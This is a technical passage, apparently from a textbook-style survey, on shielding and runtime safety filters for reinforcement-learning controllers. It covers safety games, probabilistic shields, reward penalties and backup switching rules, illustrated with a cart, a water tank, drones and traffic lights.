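Some safety rules depend on earlier events as well as on the plant's present state. To limit wear, for example, a rule may require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. Shields can enforce such rules directly. In the game used to build such a shield, the controller loses if the plant ever breaks the rule.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

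Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set out the procedure for controllers that learn by trial and error. Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever its inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Write the safety rule as an automaton.** This is a finite set of states, including an error state, with transitions that follow the plant's behaviour. For the tank, the automaton counts the seconds since the valve last moved. It enters the error state if the valve moves too early or the water level leaves its limits.
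2. **Build a finite abstraction of the environment.** This second automaton lists what could happen after each action. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real plant can do, although it may include more. The tank loses 0 to 1 litre a second and gains 1 to 2 while the valve is open. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which has no effect on safety.
3. **Combine the two automata into a game.** Each game state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
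4. **Remove the losing states.** The program first removes the error states. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region.
5. **Read off the allowed actions.** In each winning state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

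The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and take the level above 99 litres, the overflow threshold in the model.

The winning region is the largest safe set of the finite model. Step 4 resembles the backward computation of a recoverable set, but it considers every action the controller could take instead of only the actions of one backup controller.

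### The cart on a grid

We can turn the cart into such a game by measuring its gap d in whole cells and its speed s in cells per step, with a top speed of 3. At each step, the controller raises or lowers the speed by one or keeps it the same. The cart then moves s cells at its new speed. The controller loses if d falls below zero.

Braking is always the safest action. A cart that brakes from speed s moves s − 1 cells, then s − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of s(s − 1)/2 cells. The winning states are therefore those with at least s(s − 1)/2 cells left.

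Suppose the track is slippery, so the environment can add one cell to each step in which the cart moves. Braking from speed s takes s − 1 moving steps, so a moving cart needs s − 1 more cells. The table gives the smallest gap that remains after each round of removals.

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 1 with slip | Round 2 with slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
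| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Without slip, round 1 removes the states with speed 3 and a gap of 0 or 1, because even a braking cart would move two cells. Round 2 removes the state with speed 3 and a gap of 2, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0, which round 1 removed. Round 3 removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

At speed 2 with four cells left, the shield for the dry track allows braking and coasting. Accelerating would leave the cart at speed 3 with one cell left, but it would need three. The shield for the slippery track allows only braking, because a coasting cart could slip and have only one cell left, but it would need two.

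The same game can be scaled to the real cart with cells of 5 cm and steps of 0.1 seconds. One speed unit is then 0.5 m/s, so 10 m/s is speed 20, and a change of one unit per step is 5 m/s². The game without slip requires 190 cells, or 9.5 m, to stop from that speed. The real cart needs 10 m, so this shield could let it hit the wall at 2.2 m/s. The abstraction is not conservative because the grid cart slows down before it moves, while the real cart slows down gradually and travels half a cell further in each braking step.

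The game with slip requires 10.45 m, which is enough at this speed. At 0.5 m/s, however, the real cart rolls another 2.5 cm, while the grid cart stops at once. Allowing slip in the stopping step as well accounts for this extra distance and raises the requirement at 10 m/s to 10.5 m. The resulting shield blocks full acceleration below 12.65 m, compared with 12.05 m for the exact rule, so the grid adds 60 cm to the distance required.

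### Acting before or after the controller chooses

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't on the list. For the cart at speed 2 and four cells from the wall on the slippery track, a pre-shield would offer only braking. A post-shield would substitute braking if the controller chose to coast.

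A pre-shield needs a controller that can accept a list of safe actions. A post-shield works with any controller, even one that has finished training, but the action it substitutes may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the controller rank several actions, so that the post-shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

A controller trained with a shield usually still needs it afterwards. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play a two-player version of the game Snake and tested each for 1,000 games. When tested without a shield, a network trained with one won 698 games and a network trained without one won 870. When tested with a shield, they won 906 and 913 respectively. The network trained with a shield had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented.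 Penalising it for each blocked action helped, but it still won only 776 games without the shield.

### Minimum interference

A shield interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when that action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this property by constructing an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every outcome the abstraction permits a positive probability. If the shield allowed a blocked action in this environment, the plant might break the rule whatever the controller did next.

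Solving a safety game gives the most permissive shield for the model. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this shield is unique and allows every action that any correct shield would allow.

But a shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. Even if the real track never slips, the shield for the slippery track still forbids the cart from coasting at speed 2 with four cells left. A designer who finds a shield too strict should look for outcomes in the abstraction that the real plant can't produce.

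### When the guarantee holds, and how a breach appears

The shield guarantees safety for unbounded time if the game starts in the winning region and the real environment only behaves in ways the abstraction allows. From any winning state, at least one action keeps the game in the winning region whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so it always has one to offer and the game never reaches the error state. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' simulations, a car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while the same learner without one was still crashing at the end of training.

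Miller and colleagues are right to rate shielding "Yes" for safety under these conditions. They are also right to rate it "No" for "model-free", because someone has to supply the abstraction. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many shielding methods assume full knowledge of the safety-relevant part of the model, although some infer a shield from observed behaviour.

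A breach occurs when the plant does something the abstraction rules out. For example, the cart on the slippery track might brake to speed 1 and move three cells when the model allows at most two. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won from then on and call this a "paradise state", because a shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction. The name is misleading for an operator, because every action then counts as winning and a shield built exactly this way would stop blocking anything after the first breach. Engineers should log the mismatch and trigger an emergency action, such as full braking.

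Some shields keep no history and look up the allowed actions from the current gap and speed. In these shields, a breach may show up as a state with no allowed actions. If the cart lands in another winning state instead, the breach goes undetected unless a separate check compares each movement with the model.

Late sensor data can also invalidate the guarantee, because the shield looks up actions for a state the plant has already left. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

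### Probabilistic shields

If the cart's slip had no upper limit, an ordinary shield would never let a stationary cart start. A probabilistic shield, like Safe-visor, accepts a small risk instead. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

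risk(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever breaking the rule from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, so an operator should log each time this happens.

Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, TempestPy, computes these risks and connects the shield to standard Python software for reinforcement learning. Users normally have to write the model themselves, but the toolkit generates it automatically for a set of small grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. In both tests below, the team compared shielded with unshielded learners and averaged the results over five training runs.

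- **A slippery path beside lava.** The learner had a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south on certain tiles. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it achieved high rewards early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.
- **A patrolling opponent.** The shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move and used a threshold of 0. The learner quickly found the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without the shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

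#### Why a risk threshold is a weaker promise

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this guarantee covers only one decision at a time. The calculation assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards and, unlike Safe-visor's, leaves out past risks. With δ = 1 percent, the shield could therefore allow an action with a 0.9 percent risk at every step, and the total risk would keep growing.

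Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a better formula can't fully solve the problem. They prove that for any total-risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both guarantees the limit and leaves every acceptable controller alone.

The proof uses a model much like a railway junction. Suppose the junction sends a cart left or right with equal probability, and on each branch the controller can either stop or crash. The limit on the total risk is 50 percent, so a controller that crashes on only one branch is acceptable. But a shield observes only the branch the cart takes. If it permits a crash on both branches, the total risk can reach 100 percent. If it blocks the crash on one branch, it interferes with an acceptable controller that crashes only there.

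When the limit is 0, there is no such conflict, and the ordinary shield has both properties. The Safe-visor acceptance test has a similar problem, since a decision that is acceptable on average can become unacceptable because of what the controller does on another branch.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it didn't take. It blocks an action only when the risk taken along the actual path, weighted by the probability of getting there, exceeds the limit. At the junction, it permits both crashes, so it does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches and permits neither crash. It does provide that guarantee, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an ordinary shield.

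"Saturated" shields fall between these two. They guarantee the limit but would lose that guarantee if they allowed any more controllers. At the junction, one such shield permits a crash only on the left. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but give no general way to compute one exactly. Their practical method starts with a strict shield and goes through recorded decisions one at a time. It permits each decision only if the worst controller the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

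This method can also update the shield between runs, but updating it after every step could let an unsafe controller through. Its main drawback is that it needs many recorded decisions.

### Games with too many states

Like the grids used for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, these games grow exponentially with the number of state variables. On a 100 m track with 5 cm cells and a top speed of 20 m/s, the cart has about 82,000 states. A game with two such carts has almost 7 billion. TempestPy stores every state explicitly, so it can handle only small models.

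#### Computing the shield while the plant runs

Könighofer and colleagues reduce the work by analysing only situations that could arise soon. In their Snake game, a snake makes decisions only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, a program calculates the collision risk of each possible turn at the next crossing, for every position the opponent could reach by then.

Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead averaged less than a second and took about three seconds at worst. In a similar earlier study, computing a complete shield in advance took about six hours for a lookahead of only ten steps. With a 15-step lookahead, a simple learning program won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the same program trained and tested without a shield.

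The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the controller can wait for an answer, which a moving cart can't do, or safely do something else. Like other methods that look only a fixed number of steps ahead for unsafe states, it also doesn't guarantee safety over unbounded time.

#### Giving each vehicle its own shield

Brorholt and colleagues split the problem among several controllers. In their example, each car in a line must stay less than 200 m behind the car in front without hitting it. Computing a separate shield for each car fails at first, because a car can't stop the one behind from running into it. Both cars stop after a collision, so the car that was hit can no longer stay within 200 m of the car in front.

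Their solution is to let each shield assume what another guarantees. The last car's shield guarantees that the last car will not hit the car in front. The shield of the car in front can then assume that it will not be hit from behind, and so on up the line. Each shield relies only on guarantees from cars further back, which prevents circular reasoning. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

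After 12 hours, the computation of a joint shield for three cars was less than 3 percent complete. With the maximum distance cut to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute and was reused for every controlled car in a line of ten.

The joint shield may permit more actions because it can coordinate the cars. Separate shields also depend on one another, so if one car's shield fails, the guarantee for the car in front no longer holds. The designer must find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

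### Rules about what must eventually happen

A safety rule forbids something from ever happening. Other rules require something to happen, such as a robot repeatedly returning to its charging station. No finite record can show that the robot has broken such a rule, because it might still return later. A shield that only blocks fatal actions could therefore let the robot put off charging forever.

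Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, extend shielding to all "ω-regular" rules, a broad class that covers both kinds and their combinations. Their program solves a game that yields three sorts of instruction:

- The plant must never take certain actions.
- It must eventually stop taking certain others.
- If it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking at least one action from a given group.

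The shield works with controllers that assign a probability to each action. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. Each time the plant takes an action that must eventually stop, the shield lowers that action's probability. For an action from a required group, it adds γn to the probability, where γ is a constant that sets the strength of enforcement and n is the number of visits to the relevant states since the plant last took an action from the group. The shield then rescales the values so that they add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

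Suppose a robot at a junction continues working with probability 0.9 and goes to charge with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.05, after ten visits without charging, the value for charging has risen to 0.6 and its share is 0.6/1.5, or 40 percent. With θ = 5 percent, the robot is certain to charge after 340 such visits. With γ = 0.5, this takes 34 visits.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded controller satisfies the rule if it starts in the game's winning region. They also prove that, with small enough values of γ and θ, the shield barely reduces the likelihood of any finite sequence of steps compatible with the rule, though a weaker push can delay the required action. The program needs the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

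Operators can change γ while the robot runs, for instance to make it charge sooner when the battery is low. They can also add rules or forbid a failed actuator's actions, as long as the robot can still satisfy all the rules from its current state.

However, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot could satisfy the rule in the model and still run out of power in practice. If its battery lasts 500 steps, the designer should require it to recharge within 500 steps. That is a safety rule, which an ordinary shield can enforce.

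## Choosing a switching rule that also serves another objective

A switching rule can be safe and still make almost no use of the untrusted controller. Miller and colleagues show this with a plant that differs from their first three-state example in one transition. In the start state, the backup controller keeps the plant there and the untrusted controller moves it to the middle state. From the middle state, the backup controller takes the plant to the unsafe state, but the untrusted controller now takes it back to the start.

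Suppose the designer awards one point for every step under the untrusted controller. A point earned i steps from now is worth γ^i, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later points count for less. With γ = 0.995, a point earned 138 steps from now is worth about half a point today.

The only non-empty recoverable set contains just the start state, because the backup controller fails from the middle state. A rule that checks for this set never lets the untrusted controller act, so it scores 0. A rule that always uses the untrusted controller moves the plant back and forth between two harmless states forever. It scores 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ = 0.995.

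### The price of the higher score

Those 200 points depend on the untrusted controller, which nobody has verified. In the middle state, only that controller avoids harm, so the rule is safe only if the controller behaves there as the model predicts. If engineers retrain it, or a software fault changes one command, the plant can enter the unsafe state. The recoverable-set rule scores zero points, but it stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does.

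The same choice arises for the cart whose gentle backup controller brakes at 2.5 m/s². Suppose that in every test at 10 m/s, the untrusted controller began braking 10 m from the wall, at 5 m/s². A rule that maximises the use of this controller keeps it active all the way to the wall, while the recoverable-set rule switches to the backup about 20 m from the wall. Under the first rule, if the untrusted controller fails 15 m from the wall, the backup can no longer stop the cart, which hits the wall at 5 m/s.

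With a backup controller that also brakes at 5 m/s², the cart never has to rely on the untrusted controller.

Even then, the recoverable-set rule may not score highest. Suppose the cart starts at rest 10 m from the wall and the untrusted controller always commands full acceleration. The recoverable-set rule allows 14 steps of acceleration and then has to brake almost to a standstill. The untrusted controller gets 16 steps in total before the cart stops at the wall, worth about 15 points. If a rule instead alternates one step of acceleration with one step of braking, the cart moves only 5 cm with each pair of steps, and the untrusted controller gets 200 steps, worth about 87 points.

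A reward that counts only time under the untrusted controller favours the cart's slow, jerky motion, so a designer who cares about comfort or arrival time has to include them in the reward.

### A penalty that makes the best rule safe

Miller and colleagues combine safety and reward in a single score, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise. Their theorem applies to a plant with n states in which each action has one certain result. All rewards must be non-negative, and r_max is the largest. The designer replaces the reward in every unsafe state with the penalty

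p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

and leaves the other rewards unchanged. A "stationary" rule is one that depends only on the present state and involves no randomness. The theorem states that:

- Some stationary rule achieves the highest possible penalised score.
- A safe rule exists exactly when this score is at least 0.
- If it is at least 0, every stationary rule that achieves it is safe and earns as much of the original reward as any safe rule can, including rules that use memory or randomness.

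The first claim is a standard result about discounted rewards. The other claims rely on the fact that a run that never enters the unsafe set has the same score with or without the penalty. This score is at least 0 because no reward is negative. If a safe rule exists, the highest penalised score is therefore at least 0.

If a stationary rule does lead to the unsafe set, the plant must reach that set before it repeats a state, at some step k smaller than n. Otherwise it would repeat the same loop forever and never get there. The discounted penalty is γᵏ × r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)), which is more than r_max / (1 − γ). No run can earn more than r_max / (1 − γ), so the total is negative.

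A stationary rule with a score of at least 0 is therefore safe. If it also has the highest score of all rules, no safe rule has a higher original score, because safe rules keep their original scores.

Penalties for things such as fuel use or hard braking make some rewards negative. The designer can fix this by adding the same constant to the reward for every step, which raises every safe rule's score equally over an endless run.

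### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty grows exponentially with n because it has to outweigh the reward even if the crash comes late, when the penalty is heavily discounted. The table uses γ = 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1.

| Value of n | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 150 | −424 |
| 400 | −1,485 |
| 82,000 (the cart on a 100 m track with 5 cm cells) | about −10¹⁸¹ |
| 1.5 million (four variables with 35 grid points each) | about −5 × 10³²⁶⁷ |

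Standard double-precision numbers only go up to about 10³⁰⁸, so they can't store the last penalty. They can store the one for the cart, but they keep only about 16 digits, so a reward of 1 is lost to rounding when added to a number as large as 10¹⁸¹.

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues therefore replaced n with the length of a training episode, which was 150 steps in the simplest scenario and 400 in the others. With this change, the general guarantee for unbounded time no longer holds.

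For example, suppose a drone has enough charge for 1,000 steps and earns one point for every step it flies outwards under the untrusted controller. The backup controller flies it home and earns nothing. After 500 steps, the drone has just enough charge to return. If it turns back, its discounted future score is at most 16 points, because the next reward is 500 steps away. If it flies on, it earns 184 discounted points before the battery runs out. The penalty of 1,485 for losing the drone is discounted to 121, which leaves a net score of 63. The switching rule with the highest score therefore lets the drone fly on and be lost. Training episodes of 400 steps would never include the loss, because they would end before the battery ran out.

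The drone's problem is the long delay between the point of no return and the crash. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, show that the penalty needs to grow only with this delay. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between a point of no return and the unsafe set. In their version, a plant that enters the unsafe set stays there and loses C points at every step from then on. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best rule never passes a point of no return as long as

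C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The proof compares the two choices at the last moment when safety is still possible. A safe action earns at least r_min per step forever. An unsafe one earns at most r_max per step for H steps and loses C per step after that. The condition makes the safe action better.

For a cart with a top speed of 20 m/s, H is 40 steps, the time full braking takes from that speed. With rewards between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.23 points per step is enough. By the same reasoning, the penalties used by Miller and colleagues are large enough for some plants. A penalty of −424 makes the exact optimum safe forever if every crash comes fewer than 150 steps after the decision that made it unavoidable. The designer needs some knowledge of the plant's dynamics to know that it meets this condition.

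Random disturbances make the penalty grow again. Miller and colleagues extend their theorem to random plants by dividing the penalty by the smallest probability of any path of n steps. If the least likely transition has a probability of 0.1, that smallest path probability could be as low as 0.1ⁿ. With n = 150, the penalty of −424 would then become −424 × 10¹⁵⁰.

### The exact optimum and the trained network

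Training may not reach the optimum that the theorem describes. Miller and colleagues trained each neural network in 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps and tested it after every round. They then chose the version with the best reward among those that were safe in these tests. In one scenario, they had to double the width of the network to get a safe rule. The tests do not prove that the chosen network is safe in situations they did not cover.

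The trained rules were not always optimal either. In some scenarios, a rule based on reachable sets used the untrusted controller more without a violation, which would be impossible if the trained rule were exactly optimal.

The proof also shows that an imperfect rule is safe if it is stationary and its penalised score is at least 0. On a finite plant without randomness, an engineer could check a rule by running it from its starting state until a state repeats. For the cart on its grid, this would take at most about 82,000 steps. But the check covers only one starting state. To cover a range of starting states, or disturbances, the engineer needs to compute reachable sets, which requires a model.

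Some learning algorithms also add a bonus for randomness, called entropy, to keep the learner trying different actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that, with this bonus, a large enough penalty can bring the rule within any chosen tolerance δ of safety, but the guarantee never becomes exact, because a rule that keeps some randomness still gives unsafe actions a small probability. Without the bonus, a large enough finite penalty gives the same solution as a strict safety constraint.

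Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated walking and running robots, using a learned model to predict ten steps ahead. Their algorithm had far fewer safety violations than several methods that learned without a model, and earned similar rewards. It still had some violations, because the theory rules them out only if the true next state is always among those the model predicts.

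### Learning behind a perfect filter

A safety filter can catch mistakes that a learner still makes despite a penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that the filter need not reduce long-run reward, although many researchers have assumed that it lowers performance by restricting what the learner can try.

The theorem concerns the most permissive filter, which they call a perfect filter. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the plant in the largest safe set. The perfect filter passes every safe action and replaces every other action with a safe one. During training, the filter is part of the learner's environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter passes or replaces it, and the learner observes the resulting state and reward.

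The theorem has three parts:

- The plant stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with discounted, bounded rewards also converges behind the filter.
- If a controller's score behind the filter is within ε of the best possible there, then the controller and filter together are within ε of the best score that any safe controller could achieve.

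It assumes that every run starts in the largest safe set, that a perfect filter exists, and that the filter, the plant's dynamics and the rewards do not change over time. The rewards must also be bounded, and the learning algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still apply.

The proof compares two equations. Let φ(s, a) be the action the plant executes when the learner proposes a in state s. The highest achievable score V(s) behind the filter satisfies

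V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) }

As a ranges over all possible actions, φ(s, a) covers exactly the safe ones. Maximizing over all proposals is therefore the same as maximizing over safe actions, so the best score with the filter satisfies the equation for the best safe controller. That equation has only one bounded solution because γ is less than 1, so the two best scores are equal. The controller also gets the same score in operation as in training, because the same filter replaces its actions in both.

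This result holds whichever replacement the filter uses. With the cart 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a perfect filter may replace a command of +5 with coasting or full braking. Either way, the learner can still have any safe command applied by proposing it.

A stricter filter reduces performance. If the filter uses the recoverable set of the gentle backup controller, the learner can find the best behaviour only within that smaller set. A cart moving at 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall then takes at least 4 seconds to stop there. A perfect filter would let it coast for 1 second and brake fully for 2.

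This arrangement also avoids the drawback of the 200-point rule. The filter can issue the safe command itself, so safety depends on the filter and its model, and no longer on the untrusted controller.

#### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In the first task, a two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. The car's observations had 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so both filters tested relied on learned components.

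A value-based filter used a neural network to judge each proposed action. A rollout-based filter simulated the action, followed by up to 100 steps under a learned fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped safely. The team compared these filters with a standard learner, for which a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the learner's expected violations. They trained each version five times.

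The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In the goal task, both filtered learners matched the standard learner's final reward, and CPO reached the same level only after much longer training. In the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter improved fastest and ended with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting time on fast runs that ended at the wall.

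These results fit the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter may block safe actions from which its fallback controller can't stop the car. It had no violations, but that depended on a simulator that predicted the car's motion correctly. The experiments do show that a filter can be good enough for these tasks without being perfect. The theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning, so the faster progress in the circle task may not carry over to other tasks.

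### Why adding the filter later is different

A controller that trained without the filter hasn't learned what its actions lead to when the filter is in place. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and loses one point per second. A short route takes 10 seconds but passes through a gap that is too narrow to be safe, and a detour takes 30 seconds. Without a filter or a penalty for collisions, the robot learns to take the short route for 90 points. If engineers then add a filter, the filter stops the robot at the gap. The controller keeps directing the robot through the gap, and the robot loses a point every second. A robot that trained with the filter would have learned to take the detour for 70 points.

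The filter is perfect in both cases, but the theorem applies only to a controller that is close to optimal when run behind the filter. Repeated attempts like this can also cause chatter.

Adding a filter later is harmless if the controller never proposes an unsafe action, because the filter then never intervenes. It is therefore sensible to combine a penalty with a filter, so that the controller learns from the penalty to stay away from danger and the filter catches the remaining errors.

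The same reasoning applies to learning under a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that when a shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, the learner faces a new decision problem with the unsafe actions removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the learner observes the state of both the shield and the plant. In the water-tank example, the learner has to know how long ago the valve last moved, or the allowed actions will seem to change at random.

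If the shield instead replaces actions after the learner has chosen them, the designer has to decide what reward the learner should record for a blocked action. Recording the replacement's reward reproduces the arrangement in the theorem, but the learner then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since they lead to the same result as the replacement. Punishing blocked actions gives it a reason to stop without lowering the best achievable score, because the learner can avoid the punishment by proposing the replacement itself. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

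The "Yes" for the optimality of shielding in the 2023 table is therefore correct for a controller that trains with the shield, but only relative to the shield's finite model. For example, the cart's shield on 5 cm cells blocks full acceleration 60 cm earlier than necessary, and the controller can't recover that distance by learning.

### Games with running costs

Some objectives have no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A traffic light that lets queues grow causes no disaster at any particular moment, so a shield has to balance the harm of letting a poor command through against a penalty for intervening. *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute shields that make this trade-off.

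The designer specifies two running costs. One measures how badly the plant is behaving, and the other charges the shield for changing commands. The shield minimises the long-run average of

λ × (interference cost) + (1 − λ) × (behaviour cost)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If each changed command costs 1, an extra intervention is worthwhile only if it reduces the total behaviour cost by more than λ/(1 − λ). This is 0.67 at λ = 0.4 and 4 at λ = 0.8. A designer who trusts the controller should therefore choose a higher λ.

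A program finds the best shield by solving a game on a finite model of the plant with random events. In the game, the controller is the shield's opponent and always chooses the command that will raise the average cost most. The shield then either passes that command on or changes it, and chance determines the next state. This method requires no knowledge of the controller, whereas the 200-point rule can be used only if the controller's exact behavior is known.

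In the test, a neural network controlled the lights at two simulated junctions. The shield tracked only the length of the queue in each of four directions, up to a limit. Its behaviour cost was the difference between the number of cars waiting north–south and the number waiting east–west. The shield was a table of 2,592 entries that took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the network.

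For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10 percent of the network's commands. At λ = 0.4, it reduced the total waiting time even in traffic like that used for training. Lower values increased it, because the simple shield overrode a controller that was usually better than the shield. At λ = 0.5 and above, the shield never intervened. In rush-hour traffic, which the network had not trained on, a shield that gave priority to the busier direction helped at most values of λ below 0.7. Another network eventually got stuck on one setting and brought the city's traffic to a standstill. Adding a shield prevented this.

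Minimising a long-run average cost does not guarantee safety, because one crash barely changes the average. For a plant that can crash, the designer can first solve the safety game and then minimise the cost using only the actions that the resulting shield allows.

### Enlarging the recoverable set during operation

Another approach keeps the recoverable-set rule but lets the untrusted controller operate in more states over time. Over-approximation makes a computed recoverable set smaller than the true one. Removing this error everywhere would take a great deal of computing, so Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, remove it only where the untrusted controller tries to take the system.

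Before operation, a program verifies a small recoverable set. If the untrusted controller's command would take the plant out of this set, the program computes where the backup controller would take the plant from the state just outside. If it can prove that the plant would always return to the known set, or would stay forever in a new set that contains no violation, it adds the state just outside and every state the plant would then pass through. The enlarged set is also recoverable, so the safety proof remains valid. If the program can prove neither, the backup controller takes over.

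The team tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. The method needed many proofs on the first lap. It still needed about 40 on each later lap, because the car never followed exactly the same line twice.

To make each proof more useful, the program checks a box around the new state instead of a single point. The size of the box involves a trade-off:

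| Box size | Times the backup controller took over | Successful extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A larger box covers more states, so the program needs fewer extensions. But a larger box is also more likely to contain a state from which the backup controller can't keep the system safe, and one such state makes the whole proof fail.

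Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. A check against the stored set took about 10 milliseconds. Each new proof took less than a second, but could take longer than the cart's 0.1-second step. In that case, Maderbacher and colleagues let the backup controller take over while the proof finishes in the background, and use the result next time.

The method aims to maximise the time under the untrusted controller, within the limits of the backup controller's largest recoverable set. It would still score 0 in the three-state example. In return, its safety never depends on the untrusted controller.

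### Learning when to end the mission

Some backup controllers can act only once. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a six-rotor drone that must stay within a permitted volume of air. Its backup controller stops the rotors and opens a parachute. This ends the flight, so an unnecessary intervention wastes the whole mission.

The learned rule loses 1 point if the drone leaves the permitted volume and α points if it opens the parachute. If we ignore discounting and the chance to act later, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the drone would otherwise have a probability greater than α of leaving the volume. With α = 0.1, the rule accepts a risk of up to about 10 percent. It deliberately trades some safety for more completed missions, whereas the penalty used by Miller and colleagues is meant to rule out every violation.

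The one-way switch also makes learning harder, because learners usually explore by trying random actions. If the learner acts at random in 1 percent of steps and opens the parachute in half of those, fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-step flights will finish without opening it. In the first attempts, the parachute opened in every flight, so the learner had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training on flights controlled by a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary.

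Their switching rule adds up weighted measurements of the distance to the boundary, the drone's velocity and the wind, plus a term for whether the parachute is open. An engineer can read the weights and see, for example, how much a headwind changes the decision. They also avoided neural networks for the rule because these are hard to verify.

Without runtime assurance, the drone left the permitted volume in about a quarter of simulated flights in random winds. Lazarus and colleagues varied α and the fixed distance to compare the two rules at different levels of caution. At the same rate of parachute use, the learned rule kept the drone inside more often than the fixed-distance rule. This makes sense because a drone close to the boundary may be flying away from it. However, the simulated parachute affected only vertical motion. A real one would also catch the wind and could carry the drone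 out of the permitted volume.

### When no best rule exists

A designer may want the plant to stay safe, earn rewards and also reach a goal. Miller and colleagues show that a best switching rule may then not exist, even for a plant with three states and no dangers.

The plant has a start state, a goal state and a reward state. From the start, the backup controller takes the plant to the goal, and the untrusted controller takes it to the reward state, which is worth one point per visit. Either controller then returns the plant to the start. The switching rule must ensure that the plant visits the goal at least once.

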